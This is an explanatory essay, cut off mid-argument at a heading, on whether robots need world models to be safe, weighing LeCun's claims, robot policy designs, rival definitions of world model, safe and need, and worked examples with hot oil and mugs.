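# Do Safe Robots Need World Models? The Structural Argument and How to Test It

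## The claim and the background it needs

Some artificial intelligence researchers hold that a robot, drone or self-driving car cannot be safe unless it has an internal model that predicts the physical consequences of its actions. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds such models. The dispute matters in practice because engineers now build robot controllers both with and without such predictions.

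A kitchen robot is about to move a pan of hot oil from one burner to another. It can lift the pan quickly, slide it slowly or leave it where it is. Which of these is dangerous depends on whether the oil would spill or the handle would catch the sleeve of the person at the stove. One kind of robot estimates the outcome of each movement before it starts and rejects those that would end badly. Another kind has learned from thousands of recorded demonstrations which movement usually goes with a scene like this one, and makes that movement. The second robot may do the right thing, but proponents of the claim say nobody can rely on it to do so, especially in a kitchen unlike those in the recordings.

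### States, actions and policies

An embodied agent is a system that senses the physical world and acts on it through a body. (*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more widely, to include on-screen avatars and smart glasses, which can't move physical objects.) The usual way to describe such an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out the standard terms.

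A state, written s, is the situation at one moment, including where the pan is, how full it is, how hot the oil is, and who stands nearby. An action, written a, is something the robot can do in that state. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that gives the action for each situation. In practice the robot never has the whole state. Its camera shows the pan but not the oil's temperature, so the policy has to work from observations, often a short history of them.

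The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state will be s′, given the present state s and the action a. If a quick lift of a full pan spills oil one time in five, then P(oil on the stove | full pan, quick lift) = 0.2. Applying the function again to each possible next state gives the probabilities two steps ahead, and so on. Oh calls an imagined sequence of this kind a "rollout" and uses "trajectory" only for a sequence that really happened.

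The transition function is a fact about the world. Oil spills from a pan at some rate whether or not the robot estimates that rate. A robot can have a good policy without such an estimate, and the dispute is over whether that robot can be safe.

### Learning with and without a model

Suppose the robot carries pans of cold water across the kitchen. It earns 3 points for a quick delivery and 2 for a slow one, and a spill earns nothing and costs 1 point. Quick carrying spills one time in five, slow carrying one time in fifty. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

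A model-free learner tries quick and slow carrying many times and keeps a running average of the points each one earns. The averages settle near 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 for quick carrying and 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 1 = 1.94 for slow carrying, so the learner carries quickly. It stores only these two averages, and neither records spills separately.

A model-based learner records what follows each action. It learns the two spill rates, 0.2 and 0.02, which are a small part of the transition function, and calculates the same averages from them when it needs to choose. It also chooses to carry water quickly.

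Now the pan holds hot oil, and a spill loses 50 points. Once someone tells the model-based learner the new penalty, it recalculates the expected scores as −7.6 for quick carrying and 0.96 for slow, and it slows down without any new trials. The model-free learner keeps carrying quickly until enough spills have lowered its average. Oh makes the general point that an agent can reuse a learned model of the environment when its goals change, whereas a purely trial-driven learner must start again, and that real trials can be costly or unsafe.

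The example slightly favors the model-based learner. Engineers could have trained the model-free learner on hot oil in a simulator, and it too would then carry the oil slowly. The model-based learner also needed a person to supply the figure of 50, and it assumed that oil spills as easily as water. If hot oil spills more easily, the calculation is wrong, and engineers couldn't detect the error from the calculation alone.

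### Two families of robot policy

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that maps camera images and an instruction ("move the pan to the back burner") directly to robot movements. RT-2 and OpenVLA are examples. Engineers typically take a large network already trained on internet images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, 2026). The network also receives the robot's joint positions, and it outputs a short sequence of movements at a time. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, call most VLAs "primarily reactive" because they learn to link the current observation and instruction to the next action without modelling how a different action would have turned out. They expect problems in long tasks,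 with hidden objects, and wherever the robot touches things, since a movement that looks sensible at the time can make a later step impossible. These problems mainly concern whether the robot finishes the task, which is a separate question from whether it causes harm.

A world-action model, or WAM, is a robot policy trained to predict future observations as well as actions. *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes two designs, following a survey by Wang and colleagues. In a cascaded WAM such as UniPi, a video generator first produces pictures of how the scene should develop, and a second module works out the motor commands to achieve it. In a joint WAM such as GR-1 or DreamZero, one model produces the pictures and the movements together. Some WAMs predict only during training because prediction is slow, so a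 robot can use a WAM without looking ahead before it moves. DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, while conventional robot controllers run at around fifty. Fast-WAM, as *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes it, learns from video prediction but skips it when the robot acts. *Physical AI* (2026) treats Fast-WAM as a sign that prediction during training can help, but cautions that the real-world evidence is limited. Cosmos Policy, by contrast, can predict the results of several candidate actions and use the predictions to choose among them.

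### Who makes the claim, and in what words

In a lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026, LeCun said that everybody in AI was talking about agentic systems, meaning systems that produce actions in the world, but that almost none of them could predict the outcomes of their actions. He called this a very bad way to produce an action and added, "In fact, it might be dangerous." Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) also reports his definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. In the notation above, such a system estimates the transition function.

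LeCun (2026) gives the reasoning behind the remark in the lecture's slides, *World Models*, which contrast two ways to build an agent. In action prediction, or "System 1" (psychologists' label for fast, automatic thinking), the agent maps a state to an action and has no way to predict the action's effect. In planning, or "System 2", the agent uses a world model to predict the consequences of actions and searches for actions that accomplish the task. LeCun classes agents built on large language models as System 1 and AMI Labs' own systems as System 2. A VLA, as Lu and colleagues describe it, looks like a System 1 agent that controls a robot arm. Fast-WAM is harder to classify because it was trained using prediction but acts without it.

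LeCun's planning agent would handle the pan roughly as follows:

1. A perception module turns the camera images into a compressed description of the state, ŝ₀.
2. The agent proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on, and the world model predicts the state after each of them: ŝ₁, ŝ₂, up to a final ŝ_T.
3. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, which is the pan on the back burner. A guardrail cost penalises any predicted state that breaks a safety constraint, such as oil outside the pan.
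4. The agent changes the proposed actions and predicts again, searching for a sequence with a low total cost.

The planner minimizes a cost that can be written simply as C_task(ŝ_T) + Σ C_guard(ŝ_t), where the sum runs over all the predicted states. This design relies on the guardrail cost for safety, and that cost can't be computed without a world model to predict the states. This is why LeCun links prediction and safety. It also means that a planner with a bad world model, or with a guardrail that leaves out burns, could pour the oil on someone.

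On the same slides, LeCun writes that world models should predict in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, and should not be video generators or simulators of the whole world. Several of the WAMs described above generate video, so they predict consequences in a way he advises against.

LeCun has linked these ideas to safety since at least 2024, when he promised systems that can plan and have common sense "yet are steerable and safe" in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that he could not imagine building agentic systems without an ability to predict the consequences of their actions. He called such prediction "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable" when speaking to Gamble in *AI for the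 Real World*.

These statements differ in strength. "Might be dangerous" is a warning that many people who reject the full claim could accept. "The only way" is a claim about what reliability requires, and a reliable machine can still do harm. The claim that a physical machine cannot be safe without a world model combines the necessity in one remark with the danger in another. It is a fair reading of LeCun's argument, but it is stronger than any of the statements quoted here.

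He also has a financial interest in the argument. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by the time of the Brown lecture and which Gamble describes as a portfolio company of the investor Zetta. On its website, AMI Labs offers systems that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". These interests are a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the answer, though they don't make the argument wrong.

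Pascale Fung, a co-founder of the same company, gave a version of the argument at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. She said that invented facts in a text are often harmless because a person can check them afterwards, while the same kind of error in a robot ends in a collision (Leiphone published a Chinese translation of the talk as *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*). Support from outside the company tends to be milder. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) presents physical world models as a way to reduce the risk from embodied agents, which is a much weaker claim than calling them indispensable. One way they could reduce it is by letting engineers train a policy on imagined rollouts before anyone switches the robot on.

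LeCun himself comes nearest to offering evidence when he discusses self-driving cars. At the computer-vision conference ECCV in September 2026, he argued that the cars closest to driving without a human on standby rely on extensive engineering, including explicit world models, and not on imitating human drivers from masses of data (Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲：「预测像素」是伪命题，JEPA 也并非凭空而来*, again in translation). His argument is about which approach has got furthest so far, and it does not establish that a car without an explicit world model must be unsafe.

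### Objections, and the missing test

Others dispute the claim, for different reasons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that robots can act well by responding directly to their sensors, with no central model of the world. In a debate with LeCun covered by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind defended networks that learn only by predicting the next piece of text, and pointed to signs that they form internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. If something similar happens in robot policies, a VLA may contain more knowledge of consequences than its design suggests. Whether that would count as a world model depends on the definition. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers apply the term even to implicit predictive structure inside large policies.

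Another objection is that prediction does not provide the safety its supporters expect. Zou (2026) works in safety assurance, which means building justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, she points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions and still not show how safe a particular car is as visibility worsens during a drive. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025) catalogues common faults in the predictions of current driving and robot models. According to The Decoder, Wang and colleagues add that a model that confidently predicts the wrong future can set off a long chain of actions that is hard to stop. These are good reasons to doubt that a world model is enough for safety, but they leave open whether a robot can be safe without one.

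So far, researchers have argued about that question but not tested it directly. A direct test would give two robots the same body, training data and tasks, let only one of them predict consequences before acting, and count the harm each does. Even for ordinary performance, Wang and colleagues found no controlled study that compares the different WAM designs under identical conditions, according to The Decoder. *WorldFoundry* (2026) sensibly proposes that such comparisons measure whether robots finish more tasks and recover better from mistakes while running, given comparable data, bodies and reaction times, rather than how good the predicted video looks. A safety test would also need to count harm, because a robot can move the pan to the back burner and still splash the cook on the way.

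## What "world model", "safe" and "need" can mean

Comparing robots with and without world models requires deciding which robots have one, and researchers disagree on how to decide. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, exclude a purely reactive VLA unless it has an identifiable predictive mechanism. A kitchen robot that copies demonstrations could therefore count as having a world model under the first view but not the second, even if everyone agreed on how the robot works. The meanings of "safe" and "need" can vary in the same way.

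### Four ways to have a world model

A robot has an encoded model if someone can work out from its behavior alone how the environment responds to actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) of the transition function whose error, |P̂ − P|, is at most a fixed number ε. Richens and colleagues extract the estimate by giving the policy a series of either-or goals and recording which option it pursues in each.

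In a simplified version with the pan, the robot will make ten quick lifts and must first commit to one of two outcomes. It picks "more than one spill" over "at most one", but "at most two" over "more than two". If the robot is good at reaching its goals, we can infer from this switch, without inspecting the network, that the spill rate is near two in ten. A run of a hundred lifts would give a finer estimate.

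The procedure also has to work on many robots and in many environments, as the one from Richens and colleagues does under the conditions they set. Otherwise, a procedure written for one kitchen could print that kitchen's true spill rates without examining the robot. A robot may also encode a model without using it to make decisions. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

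A robot has a trained-in model if it learned how the physical world changes by training on prediction but makes no predictions when it acts. Fast-WAM is the clearest case. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained it to minimize L_act + λL_vid, where L_act is the error in the robot's movements, L_vid is the error in predicted future video, and λ sets the weight of the video term.

Training records show whether a robot had this kind of training. To test whether it made a difference, engineers can train an otherwise identical model without the video term. Yuan and colleagues did this on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of more than 50 two-armed tasks, and average success fell from 91.8% to 83.8%. Two versions that generated future video while acting scored 90.6% and 91.3%, so nearly all the benefit on these tasks came from training. But the eight-point drop doesn't show what the network learned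 from video, and the benchmark measured task completion, not harm.

Researchers can probe a network to see what it has learned. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) looks for a simple function, often a linear one, that recovers some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. In the kitchen, that fact might be the level of oil in the pan. The paper adds three checks. First, an equally simple function must not recover the oil level directly from the camera image, because then the network would have contributed nothing. Second, such a function must not recover it from the output, because then the task would have forced the network to represent it. Third, changing the network's internal value for the oil level should change what the network does. These criteria cover only states of the world and leave the effects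 of actions to later work. A probe could therefore find the oil level in a network without showing whether the network predicts that lifting the pan quickly will spill the oil.

VLAs are hard to classify here. Most have never trained on future video, but, as Zhu points out, the text they learned from is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. A VLA may therefore have a weak trained-in world model that nobody intended.

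LeCun has a consulted model in mind. The robot has one if, before it moves, it predicts the results of several possible actions and uses those predictions to choose. In his slides, LeCun calls such a model causal because it has to predict the outcome of an intervention, an action imposed on the system and not merely observed. Wang, Cheng and colleagues propose detecting one by removing the predictions, keeping the controller and the computing budget the same, and checking whether the decisions change and the results get worse. A change in decisions is enough to show that the robot was consulting the model. The results show whether consulting it was worthwhile. A planner with the wrong spill rates, for example, might do better without its predictions.

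One recent experiment tested a design that falls between a trained-in and a consulted model. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, compared two matched WAMs, only one of which let its action module use a representation of future frames at run time. On familiar tasks, the two models' success rates were within a point of each other. When the researchers changed conditions such as lighting, camera angle and object layout, success was 67.7% with the future representation and 53.8% without it. Replacing the future frames with pure random noise and running the video network over them once recovered most of the benefit. A robot built this way never generates a picture of the future and never compares two actions, so by the definition used here it doesn't consult a model. But at run time it does pass stand-ins for future frames through its video network,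 which Fast-WAM does not.

The remaining possibility is that the engineers have the knowledge. Suppose they test how fast a robot can carry a full pan before oil spills, and cap its speed a little below that. The robot obeys the cap and needs no estimate of spills. This is a designers' model, and force limits and protective stops are real examples. To detect one, an investigator would check the hazard analysis for the belief about consequences that led the engineers to choose each limit. If they would have chosen the same limit whatever they believed about spills, it isn't based on a model of spills.

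### Three senses of "safe"

Engineers may call a robot safe when it never violates a stated constraint within a stated domain. The domain might be level floors and pans under five kilograms, and the constraint might be that oil stays in the pan. If S_ok is the set of allowed states, the robot is safe when, from any starting point in the domain, it passes only through states in S_ok. LeCun's guardrails are meant to provide this kind of safety. His Harvard slides also called for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun (2024)). Safety in this sense is limited because it covers only the constraints the engineers thought to write down. If they left out hot handles, a robot could turn one toward the cook and still count as safe.

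"Safe" can also mean that the probability of harm stays below some bound. In the earlier example, the robot spilled oil on one trip in fifty when it carried the pan slowly. Suppose that one spill in a hundred burns someone (another invented figure). The chance of a burn is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 per trip, or one burn in 5,000 trips. If the bound is one burn in 1,000 trips, the robot is safe in this sense, even though it breaks the rule about keeping oil in the pan on one trip in fifty.

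That probability is a fact about the robot and its surroundings, and it may be unknown. Safety engineers therefore use a more demanding sense of "safe", in which evidence justifies confidence that the bound holds. Zou describes how they build that confidence through analysis, testing, monitoring and structured argument over the life of the system. Testing alone is slow, because to be 95% confident that burns happen on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 trips in a row without a burn. The robot in the example, whose true rate is five times better than the bound, would have only a 55% chance of completing them without a burn. The result would also apply only to kitchens like the ones in the test.

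The choice between these senses affects what a world model could contribute. A consulted model might lower the probability of harm by changing what the robot does. It might also leave the robot's behavior unchanged and still raise confidence, because engineers could check the model's predictions against what happened. An encoded model could help in a similar way. In a conference poster for *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues suggest extracting the model from a capable agent and using it to verify the agent's plans, in which case the model's users would be the people checking the robot.

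### Three senses of "need"

In its strongest sense, "need" means that safety without a world model is logically impossible. A single conceivable counterexample would refute this claim, even if it would be absurd to build.

A claim of practical necessity is harder to refute. The claim is that nobody could make a robot safe without a world model, given realistic amounts of data and computing. An imaginary robot can't refute this, because the claim is about what people can really build. Refuting it would take a working robot that is safe without a world model, or a convincing estimate that one could be built within those limits. LeCun's "only way" remark to Gamble is most naturally read as a claim of this sort, since he was talking about what engineers should build.

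In the weakest sense of "need", safe robots need world models only in that world models are the best means of safety known so far. That could stop being true within a year, and it gives regulators no reason to forbid robots without world models. *World Models: The Safety Perspective*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), supports at most this sense. It describes a world model as intended to help an agent predict changes in its environment, so that it can plan and behave safely.

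A claim that agents "need" world models can leave unclear what kind of need is meant and what the models are needed for. Richens and colleagues used "contain" in their paper's title and "need" on the poster for the same work. They argue that world models are logically necessary for an agent to reach many different goals, but an agent can be very good at reaching its goals and still be dangerous.

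The sentence "safe robots need world models" can express 36 different claims, because "world model" has four senses and "safe" and "need" have three each. Two imaginary robots help to narrow down these claims.

### The lookup-table robot

Suppose some engineers have a perfect simulator of kitchens. For every possible history of camera images, they use the simulator to find the safest movement that still gets the job done, and they write that movement in a table. Then they throw the simulator away. The robot looks up its camera history in the table and makes the listed movement.

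This robot harms the same number of people as one that runs the simulator before every movement and makes the same choices. It satisfies the same constraints, and any evidence that the simulator was accurate and the copying correct also supports confidence in the table. Because the robot predicts nothing before it acts, a consulted model is not logically necessary for safety in any of these senses. A trained-in model isn't logically necessary either, because the robot was never trained.

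A defender of LeCun could reply that the predictions still took place, only earlier and on another machine. That is true, and it means the robot relies on its designers' model. But a defender who says this concedes that the robot itself doesn't have to make the predictions, which is the point at issue.

Whether the table contains an encoded model depends on how many goals it covers. If it has entries for all the either-or questions about spills, the querying procedure recovers a spill rate of about 0.2, just as it would from a planner. If it covers only "move the pan to the back burner", an observer learns little more than that slow carrying beats quick carrying. Li and colleagues discuss a simpler case, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, because they care about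 how a system works inside as well as how accurate it is. By the behavioral definition of Richens and colleagues, a big enough table would count as having a model. Observing the robot at work can't settle the disagreement. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) makes the related point that solutions with zero training error can't be told apart by their performance on the task, whatever they represent internally.

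The lookup-table robot doesn't refute practical necessity, because no one could store its table or fill it in. A single black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 values, roughly 10^3,010, and the table would need entries for whole histories of such images. A real policy has to compress the table into a network with a few billion numbers, which must then output good actions for images that nobody listed. A VLA is an attempt to do this by learning from demonstrations. The thought experiment can't settle the serious disagreement, which is over whether a network can compress a safe table without learning to predict consequences.

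### The motionless robot

The other robot never moves. It has no trained-in model and consults nothing. It responds to every goal in the same way, so the querying procedure recovers nothing from it either. It may be still only because its motors have failed.

This robot is nevertheless safe in most kitchens. It breaks no rule about speed or force, it is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a short inspection would justify confidence in that. Taken literally, "no robot can be safe without a world model" is therefore false for all four kinds of model. This counterexample is uninteresting because people who make the claim obviously mean robots that do useful work, so the claim needs to include a minimum level of task performance.

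Staying still isn't always safe, though. If the robot's job was to take the oil off a lit burner, doing nothing could start a fire. A car that stops in the fast lane is a hazard, and a drone whose rotors stop will fall. Someone has to know enough about the surroundings to judge when stopping is harmless. When engineers make stopping the default response to trouble, that knowledge is part of the engineers' model.

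### Four versions of the claim

The encoded version is the weakest claim about the robot itself, since it requires no particular training and no computation before acting, but it is also the easiest to make true by definition. If a robot reliably carries hot oil slowly, its behavior divides the possible movements into those it makes and those it avoids, and an observer can infer that the avoided ones are worse. If that inference is enough for a "world model", then every useful robot that avoids danger has one. No experiment could find a safe robot without a world model, because the behavior that makes the robot safe would also prove that it has one.

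A numerical definition helps only if ε, the largest error allowed, is fixed in advance. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if ε = 1, every guess counts as a world model. Estimates are certain to distinguish quick carrying (0.2) from slow carrying (0.02) only if each is off by less than 0.09, half the difference between the two probabilities. Li and colleagues raise a similar worry about probes. If the function that reads the network can be arbitrarily complicated, the modelling may happen in that function rather than in the network. Richens and colleagues object on the same grounds to an older theorem, which says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. The theorem would allow a policy that always takes the same action, such as the motionless robot's, to count as a model.

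There is also the practical objection that if every sufficiently capable robot already has an encoded model, engineers don't have to build anything extra to satisfy the claim that "robots need world models".

The designers' version is also nearly a tautology when "safe" means justified confidence, because nobody can have evidence about a robot's harm rate without learning something about what its actions lead to. It isn't quite one, because evidence such as a record of 3,000 trips without a burn can exist without anyone building it into a limit, a rule or a piece of hardware.

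In the table below, "safe" means that the probability of harm stays under a set bound while the robot does useful work, and "cannot" means "is impossible in practice". To count as a refutation, a robot must both stay under that bound and do useful work.

| A robot cannot be safe unless... | Who holds or implies this | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| its behavior encodes a world model | Richens and colleagues imply it for agents that can reach many goals, though their proof concerns competence | A safe, useful robot whose choices reveal no more about the effects of actions than a guess would, under a procedure that works on other robots |
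| it has a trained-in model | No clear advocate; the results of Yuan and colleagues point this way for task success only | A safe, useful robot that never trained on predicting physical change |
| it consults a world model before acting | LeCun; Zeng and colleagues in a much milder form | A safe, useful robot that runs no predictions before it moves |
| its engineers built in their own model of consequences | Zou comes close, since she wants explicit causal assumptions behind every safety argument | A safe, useful robot whose limits, rules and hardware owe nothing to anyone's knowledge of what its movements can do |

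## The structural argument, premise by premise

Proponents tend to state the conclusion and leave the argument implicit. Fung and colleagues call world modeling essential for embodied agents and list safe operation among its results, and LeCun warns that acting without predicting consequences might be dangerous. Five steps would get from ordinary facts about physical harm to that conclusion:

1. Physical harm lies in what an action brings about.
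2. The same movement is harmless in one situation and harmful in another.
3. In open settings, such as homes and streets, nobody can list the situations in advance.
4. A safe agent's choices must therefore vary with their consequences, including in situations the agent has never met.
5. An agent whose choices vary in this way must carry a model of those consequences.

The argument is structural because it starts from what the task requires rather than from measured results. If it is sound, it covers robots that nobody has built yet, which no experiment can do. But every step has to be correct, and even then the argument gives no numbers, such as how many burns a world model would prevent.

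One small movement is enough to test all five steps. A robot arm slowly pushes a mug five centimeters to the right across a table. Before the push, the center of the mug is d centimeters from the table's right edge. The mug stays on the table if d is more than 5 and tips over the edge if d is less than 5. The mug may be empty or full of hot coffee, and a small child may be standing below the edge.

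### Harm lies in what an action brings about

Safety engineers already define their terms by outcomes. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines an accident as an unplanned event that results in a loss, such as injury or property damage, and a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. For example, a full mug at the edge of a table is a hazard, and coffee spilling on a child is an accident.

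But a push can be unsafe even if it harms nobody. If a parent catches the mug as it goes over the edge, there is no loss, but nobody would call the push safe. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for the hazard-analysis method that Thomas teaches, gives a similar example from aviation. An automatic brake that comes on during a normal takeoff counts as unsafe even if the pilots notice and switch it off in time. The premise still holds if "what an action brings about" covers every outcome that might follow and its probability, which is what the transition function describes.

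Doing nothing can also cause harm, as with the oil left on a lit burner. Suppose the hot mug is at the left edge with its handle sticking out, and the child is reaching for it. The five-centimeter push to the right would move the handle in from the edge, while a robot that stays still lets the child pull the coffee down. The handbook therefore lists failing to act among the ways a controller can be unsafe.

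*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a definition that can handle both cases. It compares how well off a person ends up, U(a), with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a default action, U(ā). The harm is the expected value of max{0, U(ā) − U(a)}. A robot that ignores the reaching child merely fails to help if the default is to leave the mug alone, but it does harm if the default is what a careful adult would do. Someone has to choose the default, because predicting outcomes doesn't determine it. The premise therefore holds, but "what an action brings about" has to mean the difference the action makes.

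### The same movement can be harmless or harmful

In the mug example, the same push is harmless at d = 30 and dangerous at d = 3. The handbook's definition of an unsafe control action likewise specifies that the action is unsafe "in a particular context". The handbook's reasoning is that engineers would never include an action that was always unsafe. Aircraft, for example, need brakes when they land. A later presentation, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023), gives the example of a computer that shifts a vehicle into park, which is dangerous while the vehicle is moving.

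This causes trouble for any rule that ignores part of the situation:

| Fixed rule | Harm that can still happen | Harmless or useful push that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Never push a mug | The child pulls down the hot mug at the left-hand edge | All of them |
| Never push with more than 5 newtons of force | At d = 3, hot coffee falls on the child | None of the pushes described here |
| Never push a mug to the right when d is less than 10 | The push takes hot coffee from d = 12 to d = 7, where the child can reach it | An empty mug at d = 8, which stays on the table |
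| Never push a mug with hot contents | At d = 3, an empty mug falls on the child's head | Hot coffee at d = 30 |
| Never push a mug while a child is near the table | The mug breaks on the floor, and a barefoot child walks in a minute later | The push that brings the handle in |

Engineers can answer this premise in practice by making every movement gentle enough to be harmless everywhere. This works for some injuries. If the arm can't squeeze hard enough to hurt a finger, the robot needs no information about the scene to avoid that injury.

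Force limits work for harms whose energy comes from the robot, but most of the energy in the mug accident does not. Suppose the full mug weighs 0.6 kilograms and the coefficient of friction is 0.3. Sliding it takes about 0.3 × 0.6 × 9.8 = 1.8 newtons, so the robot does about 0.09 joules of work over five centimeters. A fall from a table 75 centimeters high releases 0.6 × 9.8 × 0.75 = 4.4 joules, about fifty times as much, and the burn comes from heat the coffee got from a kettle. A force limit low enough to keep the robot from pushing the mug off the table would also keep it from moving the mug at all. The premise therefore still holds for robots that handle things that can fall, spill, cut or burn, and most of what people want done in a kitchen involves such things.

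### Nobody can list the situations in advance

So far, fixed rules could still work if an engineer combined them. If distance, contents and the child each have two possible values, there are 2³ = 8 situations, and an engineer could write down the right choice for all eight in an afternoon. The handbook describes a systematic way to do this. Engineers identify each unsafe action together with its context, then write a constraint that rules it out, such as "the automatic brake must not brake during a normal takeoff". The handbook claims that its four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but engineers still have to think of the contexts in which these types of error matter.

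Thirty features with two values each would make more than a billion possible situations. In *Embodied AI in Action*, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) summarize a panel of automotive and robotics specialists who concluded that listing every scenario is not feasible in settings that keep changing. The panel also warned that rigid rules can conflict with safety, as when a car has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) also doubts that a fixed set of prohibitions can govern a machine acting in real time on partial information.

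A short rule can cover situations that nobody has listed, so the size of the list isn't decisive. "Never push a mug when d is less than 10" applies to every table. But nobody knows in advance which features matter. Suppose the mug is at d = 30, a safe distance, but it rests against a chopping board that reaches to the edge, with a knife lying across the far end. When the robot pushes the mug, the mug pushes the board and the knife falls. A rule about mugs and edges doesn't prevent this unless someone thought to include chopping boards.

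An engineer might try a more general rule, "never push if anything will fall". The handbook warns against constraints like this. It tells engineers to describe an unsafe action by its context ("during normal takeoff") and not by its result ("resulting in a collision"), because they can't derive requirements from a description of the result. The robot has the same problem, because it can check d before it pushes but has to predict whether anything will fall.

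This is a version of the frame problem in philosophy, the difficulty of working out which of the countless facts about a situation matter to an action. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett illustrates it with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 correctly infers that pulling a wagon out of the room will bring the battery with it. The bomb is on the same wagon, and R1 has that fact stored, but it never infers that the bomb will come out too. The story is a problem for both sides. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* applies it to a robot with a simple rule against knocking down soda-can towers that don't belong to its operator. But R1 did correctly predict one consequence of its action. A world model that tracked the mug and ignored the board would fail in the same way.

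The best way around the premise is to restrict the setting. Engineers can put a raised rim on the table, keep boards and knives elsewhere and lock the door against children. The panel recommends defining a robot's operating boundaries early, and if those boundaries are narrow enough, engineers can list everything that matters inside them. Defenders of the premise can reply that someone has to enforce the boundaries. If a child opens the door, the robot or another device has to detect it and respond. Many buyers also want a household robot because it can work in a home that nobody has rearranged for it. The premise is close to true by definition for open settings, but how many useful robots have to work in them is a separate question. The answer could change with the price of modifying the setting.

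### Safe choices must vary with consequences

Suppose, for example, that one mug in 20 stands where pushing it would injure someone, and the safety bound is one injury per 1,000 mugs. If the robot's decision to push doesn't depend on the danger, it can push at most one mug in 50, because 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000. That robot leaves 98% of the mugs where they are and fails any sensible minimum for task performance. A robot that moves 90% of the mugs and stays within the bound must push about 95% of the safe ones and at most 2% of the dangerous ones.

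These figures are invented, and the answer depends on them. If only one mug in 2,000 were dangerous, a robot that pushed every mug would stay within the bound. Similarly, the claim about situations the robot has never met depends on how much of the danger lies in them. This part of the premise is empirical, because a robot that is safe only in familiar situations may be safe enough if new ones are rare and mostly harmless.

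Another problem is that the premise establishes only that an agent's choices vary with their consequences, not that the agent makes them by predicting those consequences. A simple cue can produce this variation. Suppose the robot pushes a mug only when the camera shows a strip of bare table beyond it that is wider than the mug. The robot would avoid almost every fall without predicting any.

Proponents answer that the cue works only while the strip of table correlates with safety. A glass tabletop can hide the edge, a tablecloth can hang past it, and the chopping board makes the strip irrelevant. Examples of danger are also scarce in training data, which may include thousands of mugs on tables but none falling on a child. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the "curse of rarity" from research on self-driving cars, where dangerous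 events make up a rapidly shrinking share of the data as scenes become more complex.

Physical knowledge might carry over to new kitchens better than a cue does, since unsupported objects fall in all of them. But a world model relies on the same camera images as the cue. If it was trained in kitchens without glass tables, it can misjudge where the table's edge is and confidently predict that the mug won't fall. Researchers have to measure whether prediction is more reliable than a cue in new situations.

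Richens, Beard and Thompson prove a theorem that seems to favor prediction. Their example uses two medical treatments, but the same numbers work for the mug. Suppose a cat will knock the mug off the table 50% of the time if the robot does nothing. A gentle push moves the mug to safety 60% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. A hard push moves it to safety 80% of the time and otherwise knocks it off. The mug survives 80% of the time with either push, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But in 10% of cases (0.2 × 0.5), the hard push breaks a mug that would have survived if the robot had done nothing, while the gentle push never does.

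A designer might train the robot with a score that penalizes breakages more when they follow hard pushes. The theorem covers this and every other score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, provided that the user's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on the agent's action. For each such score, the environment can change in some way that makes maximizing the score lead to needlessly harmful choices, even if the agent retrains.

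The theorem doesn't show that a robot will ever meet such a change. It is also as much of a problem for LeCun's planner as for a robot that relies on cues. The planner adds up costs over predicted states, which is a score of outcomes, and the two pushes have the same predicted outcomes. To tell them apart, the planner would have to know what would have happened to the same mug without the push, and the transition function doesn't contain that information. (Strictly, the theorem covers single actions, not sequences.)

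### From varied choices to a model

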